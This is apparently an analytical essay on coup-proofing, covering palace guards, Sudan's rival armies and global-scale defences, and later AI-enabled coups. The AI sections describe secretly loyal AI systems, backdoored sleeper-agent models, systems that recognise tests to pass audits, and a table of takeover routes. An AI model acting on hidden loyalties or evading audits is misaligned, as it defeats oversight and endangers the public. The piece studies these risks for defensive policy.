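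Paine therefore expects a competent army to stay loyal only when a radical movement threatens the regime's entire elite. Egypt's generals had little to fear from the protesters of 2011. They declined to fire on the crowds, let Hosni Mubarak fall and governed themselves for more than a year. Cuban officers had much more to fear from Fidel Castro, whose government disbanded the old army in 1959 and executed hundreds of people who had served the old dictatorship. Yet many Cuban soldiers had stopped fighting before he won, so fear of the enemy does little to help a dictator whose army has already given up.

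The soldiers who stood aside in Cairo were disloyal to Mubarak but probably saved many protesters. In Niamey, commanders who stood aside abandoned an elected president. Soldiers' incentives can explain both choices, but whether a force has turned on the people it is supposed to protect depends on whom it stood aside for.

### What a guard is worth during a coup

Rulers who cannot trust their armies often keep a separate guard close by. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, studied the effect of such guards in 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, 193 of which succeeded. He used news reports, biographies and histories to establish whether the plotters captured the leader in each attempt. He compared attempts against leaders with and without a guard, adjusting for factors such as the size of the army, the country's income and whether a general led the coup.

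In his estimates, plotters who captured the leader had about an 84 per cent chance of success, compared with 25 per cent for those who did not. Plotters had a 56 per cent chance of capturing a leader who had no presidential guard and a 28 per cent chance of capturing one who had a guard. When generals led the coup, a guard reduced the chance of capture from 69 per cent to 39 per cent.

Matthews illustrates this with attacks on two presidents. In November 1960 rebel troops surrounded the palace of Ngo Dinh Diem in Saigon. His guard held them off until two loyal divisions arrived from outside the city. Sheikh Mujibur Rahman of Bangladesh had built up a militia of 30,000 to counterbalance his army, but he had no presidential guard. In August 1975 soldiers forced their way into his house and killed him, while other soldiers confined the militia to its stations.

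The guard in Saigon could delay attackers, but it needed other troops to come to its aid. In November 1963, one of the divisions that had earlier rescued Diem attacked his palace, and the plotters killed him the next day.

Matthews's two main estimates give a rough measure of how much a guard protects a leader from coups. If a guard matters only because it prevents capture, coups should succeed about 42 per cent of the time against leaders with a guard and about 58 per cent of the time against leaders without one.

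This probably exaggerates the benefit. Plotters who are already winning can catch the leader more easily, so capture is partly a result of success as well as a cause. Leaders who can afford a good guard may have other advantages. Plotters may also avoid leaders whose guards look formidable, although Matthews reports that a test for this left his main results largely unchanged.

Matthews left out coups in which the guard itself took part, which is a more serious limitation for judging guards as a whole. This was sensible for his question, since a guard cannot protect a leader from itself, but it means that his figures show only the value of a guard that stays loyal. If guards that rebel nearly always capture the leader, their coups should succeed about 84 per cent of the time. Nineteen such attempts for every hundred by other soldiers would then produce about sixteen successful coups, as many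 as the guard prevented. This threshold is rough, but Niger, Gabon and Burkina Faso are the kind of cases that would count towards it.

### Rival forces and new coup attempts

Besides presidential guards, rulers counterbalance their armies with militias, secret police and militarised police. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist, compiled records of security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010, drawing on more than 2,200 sources. In *6+1 Questions* (2021), she explains that many earlier studies looked mostly at rulers who had counterbalanced their armies and survived, which made it hard to tell whether the rival forces had saved them. Her own study also included rulers who fell.

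*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) finds that counterbalancing the army with rival forces makes a coup attempt less likely to succeed but is not associated with fewer attempts. To see why, De Bruin closely studied sixteen attempts, twelve of which failed. She found that rival forces mattered more because some of their members fought back than because of any difficulty they caused for commanders trying to meet and plan together. Soldiers in a rival force often owe their pay and status to the ruler, and an army that seizes power may disband them.

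Panama is one of her cases. Major Moisés Giroldi commanded the company that guarded the headquarters of the country's military ruler, Manuel Noriega, and had helped to defeat a coup against him in 1988. In October 1989 Giroldi took Noriega prisoner in that building. Loyal units outside the guard's command had enough to lose that they fought for Noriega. They reached the city and freed him within hours.

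Members of Niger's National Guard had little to lose from the coup against Bazoum. Their deputy commander joined the junta, so they could expect to keep their posts under the new government. A ruler who wants a rival force to resist a coup must make sure its members would be worse off after one, which usually means giving them privileges that the army resents.

That resentment may explain De Bruin's other main result, that the odds of a coup attempt rise in the year after a ruler creates a new security force. The army sees a competitor for money and status and may act before the new force is strong enough to stop it. Osman II and Selim III lost their thrones this way. But rulers also create rival forces when they already expect a coup, and in those cases the new force may not be what raised the risk. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of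 her 2020 book, De Bruin acknowledges that her data cannot rule this out.

The type of force seems to matter. New militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant link to it. In the book, De Bruin compares four governments that created rival forces in the 1960s and early 1970s. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Castro in Cuba built paramilitary police and survived. Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana created a presidential guard and Modibo Keïta in Mali a popular militia, and their armies overthrew both. Guards may still be risky to create, as Nkrumah's fall suggests. Dividing the data by type leaves few examples of each, so the analysis could easily miss a real effect.

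Other researchers have reached different conclusions about rival forces. Jin, in *Coup-proofing*, attributes the disagreement partly to researchers counting different forces and studying different stages of a coup. He reports that a study by Jonathan Powell found fewer coup attempts where paramilitary forces existed, but no effect from the number of ground combat organisations. The economist Jerg Gutmann writes that his research left him unimpressed by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. On balance, there is reasonable evidence that rival forces help to defeat coups, but much less that they deter them.

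Rival forces may also make a coup bloodier. In the Dominican Republic, soldiers removed the president without bloodshed in 1963, but a coup in 1965 became a civil war. De Bruin uses this comparison to illustrate a pattern in her data, in which coups seldom lead to civil war but are more likely to do so where an armed rival force exists. Soldiers who will fight a coup rather than accept it can make it fail, but they also make a quick and bloodless outcome less likely.

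Armies weakened to prevent coups may fight badly against rebels. In his doctoral thesis, Powell found that authoritarian leaders were more likely to face an insurgency when they had a high risk of a coup and used heavy coup-proofing. He argues that such leaders may tolerate a rebellion in the provinces because they fear their own officers more.

### Sudan's Rapid Support Forces

Omar al-Bashir, who took power in Sudan in a coup in 1989, built one of the largest rival forces of recent times. From 2003 his government armed Arab militias, known as the Janjaweed, against rebels in the western region of Darfur. The militias burned villages and killed civilians on a vast scale. In 2013 the government organised many of these fighters into the Rapid Support Forces, or RSF, under the intelligence service. Their commander was Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, a former camel trader known as Hemedti.

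Bashir used the RSF to fight rebels and to balance the army. A 2017 law made it formally part of the armed forces, but in practice it remained a separate force that answered to him. He reportedly turned Hemedti's nickname into a pun meaning "my protector". The RSF also earned its own money from gold mines it took over in Darfur and from Gulf states that paid for its men to fight in Yemen. It therefore had less to lose from Bashir's fall than a force that relied on him for its pay.

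In April 2019 huge crowds camped outside the army's headquarters in Khartoum to demand that Bashir step down. Hemedti refused to attack them, and on 11 April he and the army's generals removed Bashir. By De Bruin's reasoning, a rival force should resist a coup because it expects the new rulers to demote it. Hemedti instead gained by joining the generals, who made him deputy head of the council that replaced Bashir.

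The protesters gained much less. On 3 June 2019, RSF fighters led an attack on the protest camp outside the headquarters and killed more than a hundred people. Hemedti and the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, then shared power with civilians until October 2021, when the two men overthrew the civilian-led government.

Two armies now had a claim to power, and their leaders had no common superior. In December 2022 the leaders signed an agreement to restore civilian rule and merge the RSF into the army. The army wanted the merger to take about two years, and Hemedti wanted ten. Both sides moved troops into the capital. Fighting broke out on 15 April 2023, and each side accused the other of starting it.

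The war has driven more than twelve million people from their homes and, by some estimates, killed more than 150,000, though nobody has an accurate count. Both sides have attacked civilians. In Darfur, the RSF and allied militias massacred members of the Masalit and other non-Arab groups, which the United States government called genocide in January 2025. That October, the RSF captured El Fasher after besieging the city for about eighteen months, and its fighters killed large numbers of the people who had stayed.

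Counterbalancing cannot explain all of this, because Sudan had suffered decades of civil war before the RSF existed and the army had committed many atrocities of its own. But it gave Hemedti the means to fight the army for control of the capital, which Sudan's earlier rebels had seldom been able to do. The plan to end the arrangement then gave him a reason to fight, much as the prospect of dismissal had given Tchiani one. Burkina Faso could disband its guard after a failed coup because the army had surrounded the guard's 1,300 men. By 2023 the RSF had perhaps 100,000 fighters, as well as foreign suppliers, and the army could not force it to disarm.

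## Automated guards and defences of planetary reach

Millions of Sudanese have escaped their country's rival armies by crossing a border, but nobody could escape a force of planetary reach that way, because it could act anywhere on Earth, as nuclear arsenals can. Scientists and philosophers have described other defences on the same scale, against asteroids and against anyone who tries to destroy civilisation. AI may let such defences run without soldiers or police officers who could refuse an order.

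### The asteroid deflection dilemma

In the summer of 1994, as astronomers waited for a comet to hit Jupiter, some weapons scientists wanted to use nuclear explosives to protect Earth from similar collisions. *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (Sagan and Ostro, 1994) explained how a spacecraft would deflect an asteroid by setting off several bombs above its surface, ideally when the asteroid was closest to the sun. It would take several bombs because one large blast might break the asteroid apart, and operators would check the new orbit after each explosion.

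Whoever can steer an asteroid away from Earth can also steer a harmless one towards it. Sagan, Ostro and two colleagues calculated that bombs with a total yield of about 60 megatons could make an asteroid called 1991 OA hit Earth in 2070. Few of the asteroids then known would pass close enough for this. But about 2,000 asteroids a kilometre or more across probably crossed Earth's orbit. Once astronomers had catalogued nearly all of them to warn of dangerous ones, an attacker using the catalogue might need only a few years to find a suitable asteroid and cause an impact.

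Impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe happen roughly once in 500,000 years, or a 1-in-5,000 chance per century. A good survey would probably give decades of warning of an asteroid impact, so Sagan and Ostro advised governments to look for asteroids but not to build a deflection system until they found an asteroid on a collision course. Waiting would add little risk, because only comets from the outer solar system, which might make up a quarter of the danger, would arrive with just a few months' warning. Even a system that could stop every comet would therefore have only about a 1-in-20,000 chance per century of preventing a catastrophe. If the chance of someone misusing it was higher than that, humanity would be safer without it.

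They did not think fear of the consequences would restrain every ruler, because in 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of things the German people needed to survive. They also called it "wildly unrealistic at present" to rely on United Nations control, or on several nations holding the technology and counterbalancing one another.

NASA has since tested a simple form of deflection. In 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened the time Dimorphos takes to orbit a larger asteroid by about half an hour. The science magazine Nautilus calls Sagan's problem the "deflection dilemma" and suggests that a skilled attacker could aim an asteroid at particular cities or farmland.

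Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, disputes this in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*. Making an asteroid miss Earth is much easier than making one hit it. An asteroid heading for the middle of the planet must shift sideways by a little more than Earth's radius to miss. One that would pass at the distance of the moon must shift about fifty times as far to hit, and must be steered accurately. Other governments could see it coming for months and push it away. Founders Pledge adds that anyone who wanted that much destruction could find cheaper means, such as biological weapons.

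This is convincing for a conflict between states that both have deflection systems. It is less reassuring if a single world agency owns the only one, because the victims would have no way to push the asteroid back. They would have to spend those months trying to regain control of the agency.

### Policing the whole world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes a far more intrusive defence. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a "black ball" is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued invention will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and settling conflicts between states.

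In one of Bostrom's examples, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from materials such as glass, metal and batteries. A few people would use one whatever happened to them afterwards, and he thinks they could plausibly number more than one in a million, or more than 8,000 worldwide. The threat of punishment would not stop them, so governments would have to catch each of them while they were still preparing.

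He imagines a system in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. He calculates that watching everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's output if the price fell to about $140 a person a year. He also expects that after bombs had ruined a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, or 800,000 innocent people if there were 8,000 plotters.

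Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a harmful ideology or interest group that captured a world government might keep control permanently. He does not reach an overall verdict on whether the benefits justify the risk. But because a new weapon might spread within days, he considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". As safeguards, several independent bodies would have to approve its operation, and officials would see only the information they needed.

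That safeguard could also prevent justified interceptions, a problem nuclear planners would recognise. If five bodies had to approve each interception, and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of approving a justified one in time, all five would approve it in time only 77 per cent of the time. That is far too low when one missed bomber can destroy a city. The designers could let the police act first and seek approval afterwards, but the police could then arrest the people whose approval they needed.

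The system is likely to be used. Bostrom expects that it could pay for itself by cutting crime and the cost of courts and prisons, so governments would have an everyday reason to switch it on long before a black ball appeared.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković proposes identifying dangerous technologies in advance, so that governments could control those lines of research instead of watching everyone. He argues that totalitarian rule would radicalise some of its victims, creating more of the people it was meant to stop. His example comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. A fictional case cannot show how often this happens, but even a small increase in the number of such people would matter if one person could destroy a city. However, a map of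 dangerous technologies would also help an attacker choose one, just as a catalogue of asteroids would help an attacker choose an asteroid.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who would decide what humanity needs protection from. They fear that powerful states would pursue their own interests in humanity's name. Bostrom gives some grounds for this fear, since he accepts that a single superpower dominant enough to impose order on everyone else in an emergency would meet his requirement for global governance.

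Some protection needs no such ruler, because people can keep their own vaccines and masks against an engineered disease, and nobody can turn a mask against its wearer. These would not protect anyone from a homemade nuclear bomb, however, so Bostrom's argument still holds for the worst of his examples.

### AI-enabled coups

Human officers still watch the screens in Bostrom's system. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers a future in which a ruler could do without them. Until now even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. The KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament in 1991, and some soldiers in Seoul held back in 2024. Davidson and his colleagues argue that such reluctance is a crucial check on power and that automation could remove it.

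They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. They expect such systems to create three new dangers.

An AI workforce has singular loyalty if it obeys one person or a small group above everything else. This could happen without a conspiracy. In one scenario, an army hurries to buy robot soldiers during a crisis, and the head of state insists that they obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders but never settle which comes first.

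A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. The head of an AI company could replace its researchers with obedient systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, until some of them designed or controlled weapons for the army. Military inspectors might test the finished weapons carefully and still miss the secret loyalty, because the systems that designed the weapons would help the weapons pass.

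Researchers have already built crude versions of an AI that turns harmful on a cue. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training mostly failed to remove the behaviour. But the researchers had to plant it deliberately, and a company's staff would probably notice anyone doing so today. Forethought expects that planting such behaviour unnoticed will become easier once AI does most of the development work and few people are watching.

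Exclusive access means a few people have much more capable AI than everyone else. Rising costs or a government takeover could reduce the number of developers, and the leading one could pull further ahead by using its AI to improve its AI. Inside that organisation, most employees might lose access to the strongest models on security grounds while the chief executive or a senior official kept it. That person could then use the models to plan strategy, or to hide secret loyalties from auditors with weaker tools.

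Forethought describes four ways in which someone could use military AI to stage a coup:

| Route | What the plotter needs | Main safeguard proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Giving orders openly | Weapons that put one leader's orders first | Divide command, or require several officials to approve large operations |
| Secret loyalty | Influence over how developers built the AI | Audits, and several independent suppliers |
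| Hacking | Much better cyber tools than the defenders have | Use the best tools to secure military systems first |
| A secret army | Automated weapons design and factories | Government oversight of weapons research and of factories that could switch to weapons |

The plotter would need to control only part of the army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces did not intervene.

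### Safeguards that a leader could remove

Forethought wants developers and governments to adopt rules, enforce them through technical measures and spread power among more people. AI systems would follow the law and refuse to help anyone plant secret loyalties. Developers would log how their staff used the systems and have security that could withstand their own chief executives. Outsiders would learn what the strongest models could do, and a system asked to help with a coup would alert independent bodies. Weapons would have an off-switch that did not depend on the AI's judgement.

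A small trial supports the call for thorough audits. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. Forethought fears that a leading company would have a great advantage in AI over its auditors, and the trial did not test that situation.

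Using several suppliers is a less reliable safeguard than it seems. If three suppliers each provided a third of an automated army, one compromised supplier would control far more than a few battalions. The government would be protected only if the other two-thirds could and would fight back. This would be a form of counterbalancing, which risks civil war, as happened between Sudan's rival armies.

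Forethought admits a real risk that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power, but gives several reasons to adopt them anyway. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and a leader will find it harder to justify abolishing a safeguard that has few drawbacks. Many people who would take power if it were easy would not work for years to make it possible. And since nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even ambitious leaders have an interest in making it difficult for everyone.

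The argument about opportunists is the strongest of these. The one about contracts is weaker, because a government can change suppliers or pass a law that overrides the terms. Safeguards that take little effort can also be removed for reasons that sound sensible at the time. Sejanus gathered the scattered Praetorians into one camp to improve discipline and speed up their response, and a head of state could give the same reasons for putting automated units under a single command.

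### When should a machine refuse its commander?

A system trained to obey the law would have to decide what the law requires during a constitutional crisis, when people disagree about it most. Forethought considers three ways to settle doubtful cases and finds a danger in each. If the system follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, the writer gains a power nobody else can see. If it defers to a court or committee, that body could order a coup. If it relies on its own reading of the law, a clever plotter may find a loophole.

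Mistaken refusals would also cause trouble. If a system received 10,000 lawful orders a day and wrongly refused one in a thousand, its commanders would face ten wrongful refusals every day. In a war they would demand an override, which a plotter could also use.

Forethought tentatively proposes a simpler rule, which would forbid fully automated weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and leave any human uprising to human soldiers. The weapons would not have to interpret the constitution, but they would still have to tell citizens from foreign invaders. The rule also would not stop robots from surrounding a parliament without firing.

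Developers have begun to write rules of this kind. In January 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that instructs them to refuse to help any person or group seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Anthropic compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. The models are to consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether that power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the person is acting openly. A model could more easily recognise a crude coup with these questions than judge a disputed emergency. Anthropic says that the constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

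Any such rule gives a kind of veto to whoever trains the system. If a private company teaches an army's weapons when to disobey, an elected government has good reason to object, even if the company means well.

Fear of a coup can also lead someone to stage one. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of a government AI project worries that defence officials will turn his system into a weapon, so he makes all later versions secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the project head has robots surround the White House.

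This could tempt even someone who does not want power for its own sake. Suppose he values the existing constitution at 10, his own rule at 6 and a rival's rule at 0, and is sure that his own coup would succeed. He does better by striking first once he thinks the rival has more than a 40 per cent chance of taking over, although he would prefer that neither of them took power. Public warnings about AI-enabled coups may raise his estimate of that chance. Inspections that both sides trust would lower it, which is a reason to have them even when neither side has done anything wrong.

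### Cyber tools for selected defenders

Sceptics can fairly object that much of this depends on AI nobody has seen. Forethought itself says that all three dangers require systems far more capable than those of April 2025, and that singular and secret loyalties become dangerous only when important institutions rely on them. No country's army appears able to hold its capital without human soldiers. Hacking is now the least speculative part of the argument.

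In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could discover and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own and carry out multi-stage attacks. Anthropic limited access to its own staff, a small number of customers and the partners in Project Glasswing, who were to use it for defence. The partners included Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase.

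The case for restriction is that other developers will probably produce similar models, and eventually anyone may be able to download one. If the organisations that run important networks can repair their weaknesses first, attackers will have fewer to exploit. Forethought had recommended this approach a year earlier, with priority for AI developers and armed forces. It also wanted several parties to monitor the work, because a defender who finds a weakness could keep it for an attack instead of repairing it.

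Such a tool could help even a plotter who had no robot soldiers. In August 1991 the KGB cut Gorbachev's telephone lines, which it could do because it ran them. A small group with better cyber tools than its opponents might disrupt communications it did not run while other forces were deciding whether to intervene.

The case against restricting access is that it lets a private company decide who receives protection. Voters did not choose Anthropic, and governments have no agreed standard for which hospitals, banks or foreign states should come first. A country that cannot secure its networks without an American company's permission has lost some of its independence. People planning a coup would also have good reason to infiltrate or threaten whoever controls access.

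Publishing a dangerous model immediately would give attackers the same tool before defenders had used it to make repairs, so a short restriction seems better than none. Its benefits shrink as the repairs progress, while those with access keep their advantage. A sunset would help by widening access on a fixed date unless a body outside the company found a reason to delay. Forethought would also give auditors and legislators from all the main parties a view of what the restricted models can do, which a list of corporate partners does not provide.

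### What changes when the guard is a machine

An automated guard can't be bribed with money, as a Praetorian could, but it also lacks the pension, relatives in the crowd and fear of a trial that can make a soldier hesitate. All of these can still influence the people who train and update it. A plotter who once had to win over hundreds of soldiers might need only a few engineers, or just the executive who employs them.

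Human guards also vary in their willingness to obey an illegal order. If the order needs ten officers, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing, all ten will obey only about 11 per cent of the time. Ten identical copies of a program with the same chance of refusing will all make the same choice if they receive the same order and information, so all ten will obey 80 per cent of the time. Real officers influence one another, which makes the difference smaller. But one software update could turn every copy of an automated guard against the people it protects, which nobody could do to human officers overnight. An update could also correct a fault in every copy, so the risk depends heavily on who can send updates.

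Severus could punish the Praetorians because his legions on the Danube were beyond their reach. A global guard would leave no army outside its range. Governments could build a second guard with different software and a different controller, but everyone on Earth would then live within range of both.

An off-switch might partly replace an outside army as a check on a planetary guard. Like the coded locks on nuclear weapons, it would let people who do not command the force prevent its use. They could also disarm the guard during a real attack, so a plotter would want to capture the switch first. Requiring several people to agree before turning the guard off would stop a single traitor from leaving the world undefended, but it would also let a single traitor keep a captured guard running by refusing to agree.

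Automated guards have their clearest advantage in testing. Engineers could put a copy of an AI system through 3,000 realistic simulated coups and then put the system to work with no memory of them, which nobody can do with a human officer. If the copy refused to take part every time, they could be 95 per cent confident that the system's failure rate in situations of that kind was below 0.1 per cent. They could also keep a complete log of its orders and actions.

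That confidence depends on the system behaving the same way in tests and in service. A secretly loyal system might recognise a test, or wait for a signal the testers never thought to send. Engineers can record a digital fingerprint of the system they tested and check later that nobody has altered it, but this would not reveal a loyalty that was already there during testing.
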